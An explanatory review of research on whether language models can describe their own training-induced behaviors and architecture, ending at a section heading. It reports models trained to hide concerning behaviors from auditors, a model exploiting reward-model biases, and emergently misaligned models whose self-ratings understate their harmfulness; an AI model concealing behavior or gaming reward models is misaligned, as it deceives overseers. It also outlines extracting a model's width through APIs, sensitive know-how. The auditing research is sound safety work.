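A self-description is more useful if it changes when the behavior does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-descriptions do this. They first induced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in general, by training three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code.

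At each stage, researchers scored the models' responses to provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. Across 15 models, the response scores and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79.

| Average score, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) | Measured | Self-rated |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
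| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Retraining cut the trivia models' self-ratings by about three quarters but their measured harmfulness by only 40%. The two smaller models account for most of this gap, and a developer who trusted their self-ratings would have thought they were nearly repaired. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because measured harmfulness counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt.

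Another problem with the trivia results is that a model taught to answer questions wrongly may also answer wrongly when asked whether it is good or evil, which would raise its self-rating without any self-knowledge. This explanation fits the insecure-code models less well, and their self-ratings also rose, though not as much.

### One direction in the activations

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the risky-choice training changes a model internally. They trained a LoRA adapter in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added to that layer's output. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line, whether the model was reading a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The adapter therefore acted much like a *steering vector*, a fixed vector that an experimenter adds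 to a model's activations to push them toward a concept.

The researchers also trained a steering vector without an adapter, and the model identified its attitude to risk at least as well. For a model trained to choose the safe option, the words most closely associated with the vector taken from the adapter included "cautious" and "lowering".

This suggests an explanation without any need for introspection, in which fine-tuning strengthens an existing representation of risk that affects many kinds of output. The model then picks risky options and also becomes more likely to say "risky" when asked about itself. Lindsey instead takes the same result as evidence that the self-description comes partly from an introspective mechanism. Asking the steered model about other people's attitudes to risk would help test this. If it describes everyone as risk-seeking, the vector has changed how it talks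 about risk in general, and its self-description is not evidence of introspection.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small a change is enough. A LoRA adapter replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r) × BA

where α is a scaling constant, B is a matrix with r columns and A is a matrix with r rows. The number r is the adapter's *rank*. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,000.

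Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned models on three of the tasks that Betley and colleagues introduced: making risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to make the other player say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

| Answers that described the learned behavior | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game ("ring") | Word game ("spring") |
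|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A rank-1 adapter in one layer could produce self-descriptions, and a single steering vector captured most of the effect. The effect transferred poorly between domains. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model on risky choices and, separately, on insecure code, the two sets of vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Vectors from one task produced correct self-descriptions on the other only 10–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts rather than have unified self-awareness.

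That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A vector that makes a model take risks carries information about risk, and there is no reason it should help the model describe its code. If models had a general ability to describe themselves, it would probably be in the original weights, which neither vector changes, so the vectors would look just as unrelated as they do here.

### Random preferences

A one-word answer such as "risky" leaves a lot of room for simple explanations. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something much harder to get right by accident. They introduced the method that Atkinson and colleagues later used with Qwen3, in which a model learns characters' hidden preferences from their choices. Macbeth, one of the 100 characters, always chooses between condos. The researchers gave each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, a random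 weight w between −100 and 100, and Macbeth prefers the condo with the higher total

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the value of an attribute, converted to a common scale. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini trained on 50 choices by each character.

The researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The stated and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

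Because the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and knowing what people usually like in a condo doesn't help a model guess his preferences. The models' answers before fine-tuning confirmed this, with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned versions later learned. The fine-tuned models also couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices, since those were in other conversations. However, an outsider with the training examples could estimate the weights from the choices, as the researchers did, so the result doesn't meet Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection.

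Plunkett and colleagues made the reports more accurate by fine-tuning the models on the correct weights for half of the characters. The correlations for the other half then rose to 0.74 and 0.75. In studies of people reporting their own weights, the highest correlation is about 0.80.

The practice also helped with 100 characters whose preferences the models had never trained on, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model relies on common sense when it decides which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and another model's common sense might predict the first model's weights just as well.

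### Stored self-descriptions

Random weights rule out guessing, but they don't show how the model arrives at its answer. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices might also have taught the models to state the right weights without introspection. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes the general problem. When an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model reports the change correctly, the intervention may have caused the report directly rather than through the changed state. For example, training on risky choices might store the statement "I am risk-seeking" in the model's parameters. If something later removed the model's preference for risk, the model would still call itself risk-seeking.

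Training can't give a model a correct self-description for every situation it might face. A self-report that depends on the state it describes is more likely to stay accurate in a new situation.

Atkinson and colleagues provide the best evidence against a separately stored description, at least for Qwen3. By the time their 32-billion-parameter model's reports matched its choices, the parts of the adapter that mattered for the choices were five or six layers earlier in the network than before. The researchers suspect that a model can state a preference only if the preference is stored early enough in the network for the model's existing verbalization mechanisms to use it. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they trained every layer.

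They also identified the parts of an adapter that mattered most for choosing and switched on only those while the model reported. They did the reverse too, switching on only the parts that mattered most for reporting while the model chose. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This adds to their evidence that choices and reports draw on the same preferences, but the results varied a lot between adapters. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of the accurate models may be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer for unrelated reasons.

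Even if the model uses the same stored preferences to choose and to report, they may not be knowledge about itself. Because the prompt asks the model to imagine being Macbeth, it may have learned only that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and use this fact about a character for both tasks.

Preferences that researchers install may also be unusually easy to describe. *The Quine Test* (2026) checks whether a model's description of itself lets another model make the same choices on 110 forced-choice questions. A model whose preferences came from an explicit policy described them well enough for the other model to match its choices, but models' descriptions of their native preferences did not reliably help. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason for this difference.

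### Training models to report what changed

Several groups have tried to make self-reports reliable enough for auditing. Goel and colleagues introduced *difference-interpretation tuning*, which trains a model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger models and more kinds of behavior.

Researchers start with a model M and make many fine-tuned copies, each with a known behavior. The i-th copy consists of M and a set of weight changes Δᵢ. They then train one more adapter, A, which is the same for every copy. Its job is to make each copy answer a general question x, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, with a correct description y of its own behavior. Training minimizes

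L(A) = −E[ log P(y | x, M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A) ]

where ⊕ means "with this adapter applied" and E is the average over copies, questions and descriptions. Only A changes during this training. The same question has a different correct answer for each copy, so A can't succeed by memorizing one answer. It has to make use of whatever Δᵢ does to the model. The researchers then apply A to copies it has never met.

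Goel and colleagues first tried this on thousands of copies that brought up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when a message began with a certain code. On 100 new copies of Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topic. When asked directly, the copies scored 1.21, and guesses another model made from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. For the news stories, an adapter trained for that task raised the score from 1.00 to 4.22. The copies already contained the gist of the stories but couldn't state it without the adapter.

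The skill was narrow, though. Adapters trained on topics failed on headlines, and vice versa. An adapter trained to report the code instead of the topic got 0 of 100 right in each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working out what triggers a behavior may be harder than identifying the behavior, much as it is harder to find the password that makes a program print a message than to see that the program can print it.

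### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues trained their main adapter on copies of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned to show six kinds of behavior. One copy mentioned tidal pools in any context, another always chose the cheapest home, and another downplayed fire risks. They then added a round of preference optimization, which taught the adapter to favor accurate descriptions over plausible but false ones.

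The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning behaviors and were trained not to disclose it. An AI agent questions a model with the help of one or more auditing tools, then makes ten guesses about the model's concerning behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right. With the adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that examines a model's internals.

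The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. This is a lenient measure, since an auditor who doesn't already know the behavior still has to pick the correct description out of the false ones.

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On new behaviors of the kinds used in training, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. A greater variety of training behaviors also helped, but mainly with similar behaviors. Training on seven kinds of behavior instead of one raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy reached only 10% and stopped improving after five kinds.

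The adapter was better at listing habits than at explaining them. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which is the model that scores answers in RLHF. The trained model had 52 habits, all of which served the goal of getting high scores. Its self-descriptions covered 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. One of the 16 was a habit the model had generalized to without direct training. But the self-descriptions never mentioned the goal of getting high scores. The adapter's training may explain this, because the correct answer for each copy described a single behavior.

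### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, researchers chose a behavior, trained it into a model and then asked the model about it. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer support is more likely to worry about side effects, such as a greater willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such changes.

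They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that people had posted on Hugging Face, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They scored each version's responses to 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and privacy violations, and subtracted the original model's score:

change in category c = average harmfulness after fine-tuning − average harmfulness before

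The adapter had to classify the model as safer, riskier or neither in each category. In a harder version, it also had to estimate the size of the change. The researchers built a standard introspection adapter and another that receives the original layer's output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs. They compared both with a probe trained on the same models' activations.

| Average of accuracy and F1 scores | New models | New categories | Both new |
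|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, no adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Adapter with separate inputs | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which scores about 25. Both adapters did much better, so the method can detect unplanned changes. Results were weaker on the hardest test, where both the model and the category were new. For Gemma, the better adapter identified the direction of the change 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. Qwen's results were better, at 56.3% against a baseline of 48.4%.

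### Self-knowledge or an outside decoder

An introspection adapter might help a model report information it already contains, or it might work as a decoder, a separate tool that has learned to recognize the traces fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest how a decoder could work. If fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector to the activations whatever the text, that vector will also be present when the model processes a question about its training, and the adapter could learn to translate it into words.

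Shenoy and colleagues favor the first explanation because very small adapters work surprisingly well. With Qwen3-14B, one trained vector in a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, and a rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. An adapter this small could hardly contain a dictionary of behaviors, so most of the ability to describe them must come from the original model. But the model may not have represented its own behavior before the adapter was added. It could instead use existing concepts, such as risk and fire safety, to interpret a trace in its activations, much as it would interpret a hint in the prompt.

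Outsiders can extract some of the same information. Yoshida and colleagues' probe roughly matched the standard adapter, and they conclude that classification results alone show no clear practical advantage for introspection training. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to identify what a LoRA adapter does from its weights, without running the model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to find anomalies in the weights of other networks, though these had only about 2,000 parameters. An adapted model clearly has better access to its hidden behavior than an outsider who sees only ordinary replies, but its advantage over an outsider who can examine the weights or activations is much less clear.

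Trained reports can also draw on both surface patterns in the text and information the model has about its own reasoning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to review its own outputs in the role of an honest second persona. The paper swaps training data between Gemma and Qwen models to estimate how much each source contributes to the reviews, and finds that the two effects are about equally large.

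A fairer test would train an outside model on the same activations and labeled copies as the adapter, then compare their descriptions of new copies. If the outside model did as well, self-knowledge would not be needed to explain the adapted model's success. AuditBench comes close to this comparison, since some of the tools the adapter outperformed also translate activations into words, but those tools had different training.

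Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter can reveal behavior that a model had from the start. They fine-tuned copies of two AuditBench models and, for each model, trained an adapter to report only the behaviors they had added to the copies. When they applied the adapters to the two original models, 8% and 10% of the answers described the original hidden behavior, compared with none before. This is some evidence that adapters can report more than recent changes. But many of the behaviors that an original model reported with an adapter came from the adapter's training, and the model didn't have them. The researchers do not claim that the adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

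## Layers, width and parameter count

Fine-tuning changes what a model does, and with suitable training the model can describe some of those changes. It has much less evidence about its own size. Before training begins, the developers choose the number of layers (the model's *depth*) and the number of values used to represent each token (its *width*, or hidden dimension). These two choices largely determine the parameter count, and all three normally stay fixed from then on.

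Kind (2025), in *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection*, separates two abilities that a model might have. *Architectural introspection* is the ability to report on its own architecture, such as how many layers it has or whether it is a mixture of experts, without having learned this in training or from any other source. *Hardware introspection* is the ability to report on the machine it runs on, such as how much memory the chip has or whether overheating has slowed it down. Kind thinks some architectural introspection is attainable in theory, but finds it hard to imagine how a model would acquire hardware introspection. An overheating chip does the same calculations and produces the same tokens more slowly, and neither the text nor the activations record the delay. People have neither ability, and learned about neurons by studying brains from the outside.

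### What could tell a model how many layers it has

During pretraining, knowing a layer count helps a model predict text only when the text states one, and that text may describe a different model. Training on a document that says Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers teaches any model to predict "64" there, even a model with 40 layers.

A model could in principle count its own layers. Each layer has its own weights, so each could add one to a running total in the activations, and the last could turn the total into a word. But a running total doesn't help to predict ordinary text, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Developers could reward correct answers directly, but the right answer for a given model never varies, so the model could memorize it without counting. Numerical precision is more promising, because researchers can run the same weights in several number formats, so the right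 answer varies. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) reports that models with special training name the format almost every time.

Another problem is that a model could at best sense how many of its layers have an effect, which may differ from the number on its specification sheet. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the numbers it receives, so a layer whose output is always zero changes nothing. If an engineer inserts such a layer into a 32-layer model, the new model gives the same replies as the old one to every prompt, including "How many layers do you have?" If the old model answered "32", the new one does too, although it has 33 layers.

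### What existing studies compared

Early results on this kind of self-knowledge look better than they are. A revised version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that GPT-4 got 85% of a set of two-option technical questions about itself right, where guessing would get about half. Typical questions asked whether human feedback can change the model's weights and whether its input is usually longer than a million tokens. Anthropic wrote the questions for models similar to its own, so the answer key contained nothing specific to GPT-4, and anyone who knew how language models generally work would have done well. One question asked how many parameters the model's attention layer has and offered only 9 and 3 as answers, although the real number is certainly in the millions.

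In *Another Blueprint In The Wall*, Khadangi (2026) held 60 sessions with six frontier models, which produced detailed architectural designs. The designs mostly shared the same outline, but Khadangi had no access to the real architectures to compare them with. No published study appears to have compared models' reports of their own depth, width or parameter count with both the true figures and an outsider's estimates.

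Such a study would have to specify what the outsider is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues point out that the hidden preferences in the experiments by Plunkett and colleagues were privileged information only relative to an observer limited to a single conversation. The same issue arises with model size, because an outsider can infer little about it from one short reply but can infer a good deal from millions of replies.

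To support a claim that a model has privileged access to its own size, its self-report would have to be more accurate than an informed guess by an outsider with comparable computation, based on the developer, the release date and the usual sizes of such models. When a developer keeps a model's size secret, measurements that take more computation can provide a figure to check the self-report against, but that check is only as reliable as the measurement.

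### How output scores reveal width

Width is the easiest of the three to measure from outside, because of the way a model chooses its next token. Its last layer produces a list of d numbers, h, where d is the width. The model then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row of d weights for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result, z, contains a score for each token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. A vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens, while d is typically a few thousand. All 100,000 scores are computed from d numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

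A toy model with a width of 2 and a four-word vocabulary shows how this reveals the width. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Its row of W | Score for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Score for prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Score for prompt 3, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| bird | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| fish | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The score for "fish" after prompt 2, for example, is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. An outsider who sees the scores but not W or h can still notice that each word's score for prompt 3 is twice its score for prompt 1 plus its score for prompt 2. They could have worked out this rule from "cat" and "dog" alone and used it to predict the prompt 3 scores of 10 for "bird" and 5 for "fish". The scores for any further prompt would also be a mixture of those for the first two, because any pair of numbers is some mixture of (1,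 2) and (3, 1). If the width were 3, the third prompt's scores usually wouldn't be a mixture of the first two, but a fourth prompt's scores would then be a mixture of the first three.

The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that can be combined to produce all the others. Here it is 2. In general, the matrix of scores over many prompts has rank at most d, and its rank is exactly d if W and the collected values of h both have rank d. An outsider can therefore add prompts until the rank stops rising and take the final rank as the width.

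Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) instead looked for the point where the independent components of the matrix suddenly become tiny. For a Pythia model of width 2,048, the number of substantial components rose with each added prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048. The method's estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models.

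The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions. This is a real case of the mismatch in the 33-layer example. If GPT-2 Small could detect its own width, it might well report 757, and a researcher checking against the specification sheet would mark the answer wrong.

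The method also worked on commercial models. Their *APIs*, the interfaces through which programs send prompts to a model, didn't return full lists of scores, but in 2024 some returned enough information to reconstruct them. Carlini and colleagues found a width of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200. OpenAI helped confirm that the approach worked. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

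### Estimates through restricted APIs

Most commercial APIs now return at most one probability per step, that of the token the model produced, and no longer let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much an outsider can still learn. Their method, NightVision, relies on the same limit on rank but has to build the matrix from single probabilities, which takes a very large number of requests.

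NightVision estimates a model's depth from its response time. The time a model takes to process a long prompt grows roughly in proportion to the model's depth, its width and the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues fitted this relationship on models of known size, then used it to estimate the depth of others. They calculated the parameter count from the estimated depth and width, assuming a standard design similar to Meta's Llama models.

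Across 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters, NightVision's estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixtures of experts. It got the width exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. Given an accurate width, its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. For smaller models the error was often over 100%, probably because reading the prompt doesn't account for most of their response time.

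An outsider studying a secret model wouldn't have an accurate width to start from. When Ellis and colleagues used NightVision's own estimate of the width throughout, its average errors on a group of larger models were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The timing results also depend on knowing something about how the provider runs the model, and the researchers haven't tested them across different commercial setups.

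NightVision is also expensive. It used about 400 billion tokens on a typical model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method needed for similar accuracy. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000.

With errors this large, a self-report could easily look impressive by luck. If a model with 100 billion parameters outputs an estimate of 70 billion, its error is 30%, which is smaller than NightVision's average. But it may have produced that figure only because 70 billion is a common size for published models. A test would need many models of different and preferably unusual sizes, to see whether the self-reports rise and fall with the true figures.

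### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its written answers alone, by measuring how many obscure facts it knows. Unlike the answer to a math problem, the year a minor museum opened can't be worked out, so a model that knows it must have stored it. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Li cites research that puts a model's storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the year would occupy at least two or three parameters. A model that knows a great many such facts must therefore be large.

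Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Easy ones cover facts such as the capital of Portugal, and the hardest include the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li then fitted a line to the scores of open models, whose sizes are public:

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

where A is the model's score and N its number of parameters. For a closed model, Li measures A and solves for N. In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91), and a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. For mixtures of experts, total size predicts the score better than the number of parameters active for each token.

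When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. Li's 90% range extends about a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The method is coarser than estimating size from a model's price and speed, which Li describes as uncertain by a factor of two or more.

By Li's formula, every five extra percentage points in a model's score double its estimated size. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate the size of cautious models, because the scoring treats "I don't know" as ignorance. On one of the harder tiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which would make it look more than 20 times smaller. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals and regards the estimates for such models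 as lower bounds.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on Twitter. *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reran the analysis and found two main problems.

One problem was in the scoring, which at the time gave a model one point for a correct answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. The paper stated that a model's average for a tier could be negative, but the code raised negative averages to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more when they don't know. With this floor, models under 1 billion parameters scored about 0.05 and those over 500 billion about 0.57. Without it, they scored about −0.39 and 0.51. Removing the floor makes the gap much wider, so a given lead in score over the largest open models implies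 a smaller increase in size.

The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400, mostly because several people or places share a name. They also noticed ambiguities that they couldn't detect automatically. For example, the question of when Oxford University was founded could be answered with 1096, when there is evidence of teaching there, or 1248, the date of its royal charter.

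Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC take the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices like these, and they aren't confident in the new estimate either. But they confirmed that scores rise steadily with size among open models, and they consider the basic idea sound.

A commenter objected that any scoring rule is arbitrary, and that the floor at least makes the method better at predicting the sizes of open models. Removing the floor did lower the R² for those models from 0.917 to 0.815. But Sturb and LawrenceC had also tried a milder penalty for wrong answers, which fit the open models better than either (0.925) and produced size estimates for closed models that seemed quite low to them. So a good fit among open models doesn't show which rule to trust for a model that scores higher than any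 open model.

Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the set of open models, and conceded that the method couldn't yet reliably size closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li's reply had given 7.6 trillion under the same penalty-free scoring. The calibration includes only two sizes of open model at the large end of the scale, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the stated range. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5.5's actual size.

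*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, rather than from its knowledge of obscure facts. Nearly every developer's training data includes these texts, so differences in training data should matter less. The method gives a lower bound on size. Its estimates fit 19 open models well (R² = 0.95), and the bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models tested. Nikolić also applied the method to 21 closed models, but only their developers can check those results.

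### When a model measures itself

A model with the right tools could apply any of these methods to itself. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 has already done so while carrying out the experiments for Li's revised paper under Li's direction. It estimated that Opus 4.8 has 236 billion parameters, with a range of 74 to 753 billion. The estimate is probably too low because the model often declines to answer.

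This is inference from public evidence and requires no privileged access. An agent running GPT-5.5 could send the same questions to Opus 4.8 and get much the same figure. The agent running Opus 4.8 would also need to know which row of the results described its own model, and recent Claude models generally don't know their version unless the prompt states it.

Without tools, a model doesn't see its output scores as text or know how long its replies take, so it can't use the methods for width and depth. It could still reason that it must be large because it knows obscure facts, such as when a little-known bridge opened. But GPT-5 knew far more of Qian and colleagues' financial facts than it claimed to know, so a size estimate based on its claims would probably be too low.

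Researchers could test whether open models can report their own size at release, before the published specifications can enter training data. They would ask each model for its depth and parameter count without a system prompt. For comparison, they would ask a second model to guess the same figures from the developer's name and the release date. The developer's own fine-tuning data might still contain the answer, so a correct self-report would not prove that the model had inferred its size.

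Changing the model's depth would be a stronger test. Researchers can delete some of the layers, or run some of them twice, and ask the model again how many it has. A memorized answer should stay the same, so memory would be a poor explanation for an answer that rose and fell with the real depth. Deleting layers can also make a model's writing worse, and the model might infer from this that layers are missing. A second model should therefore estimate how many layers remain from the altered model's other replies, to test whether the writing alone reveals the depth.

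## Numerical precision, sampling temperature and expert routing

A model's sampling temperature and numerical precision can change after training, unlike its depth, and in a mixture of experts the router selects experts separately for each token. A model that consistently reports such facts correctly as they vary must be getting them from the text in its context or from its own computation, not from memory.

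### Judging temperature from a sentence

Temperature affects only the last step of producing a token. The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the sampling procedure then picks token i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two words are possible and one scores 2 points higher than the other. At T = 0.5, the procedure picks the lower-scoring word about 2% of the time, and at T = 1.5 about 21% of the time. The model's layers have finished their work by this point, so their activations for a given text are the same at every temperature. The only trace of the setting is in which words come out.

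When Comșa and Shanahan directly asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. Sometimes it interpreted the question as being about body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded that its temperature was low because the sentence was plain and factual. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

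This fits Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition of introspection, because the temperature affects the sentence, which in turn affects the report. They add that a reasoning model could do all of this in notes the user never sees, which would look more like a person's inner monologue. They mention that some of the judgments were wrong, but they did not measure how often they were right.

Comșa and Shanahan also raise a problem with their method. A model works from the text of the conversation, so if an experimenter gave it another model's conversation, it would carry on as if it had written the earlier replies. Its report might then describe the other model's temperature. To reduce this risk, they asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single reply.

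### Comparing temperature reports with outside guesses

To test what models' judgments of their own temperature depend on, Song and colleagues first asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or a sentence without specifying either, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the animal was imaginary.

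A model could in principle have better evidence of its sampling temperature than an outside reader has. When it processes its own sentence, it computes how probable each word was, and a run of improbable words suggests a high temperature. Strange words are no longer improbable after a request for a crazy sentence, so a model using these probabilities would not mistake them for a sign of high temperature. These models did make that mistake, which suggests that they were relying on the style of the sentence.

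Song and colleagues then compared three ways for a model to judge the temperature at which a sentence was written, using sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. In self-reflection, a model judged its temperature in the same reply as the sentence. In within-model prediction, the same model received the sentence and a description of the original request in a new conversation. In across-model prediction, a different model received the same information. Accuracy was no better than chance. Self-reflection had no advantage over prediction, and models judged their own sentences no better than other models' sentences.

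The tie between self-prediction and cross-prediction means little here, because a task that every model fails can't show which has better access. The chance-level result in self-reflection is more informative, since a model with access to its temperature should have been right despite the misleading requests. High temperatures probably added some errors in self-reflection, because the model's verdict was sampled at the same temperature as the sentence. But within-model prediction ran at a temperature of zero and did no better.

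All four models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and a single sentence contains little evidence of the sampling temperature. A model might do better with several pages of its own text, but so might an outsider. Lindsey would not count even an accurate judgment of this kind as introspection, because his definition excludes inferences a model makes purely by reading its own output.

### What quantization changes

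Quantization should be easier to detect from the inside, because it changes the weights and therefore the activations in every layer that uses them. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. With a step of 0.1, these could run from −0.8 to 0.7, and a weight of 0.43 would become 0.4. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so the step over the same range could be 0.00625. The weight would then become 0.43125, and the rounding error would be 24 times smaller.

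Engineers use several methods that handle these errors differently. Round-to-nearest (RTN) applies the formula to each weight separately. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. AWQ rescales the weights beforehand to protect those that matter most for typical inputs. Engineers also choose a group size, the number of neighboring weights that share a step size. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain quite different errors.

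### Asking quantized models about their precision

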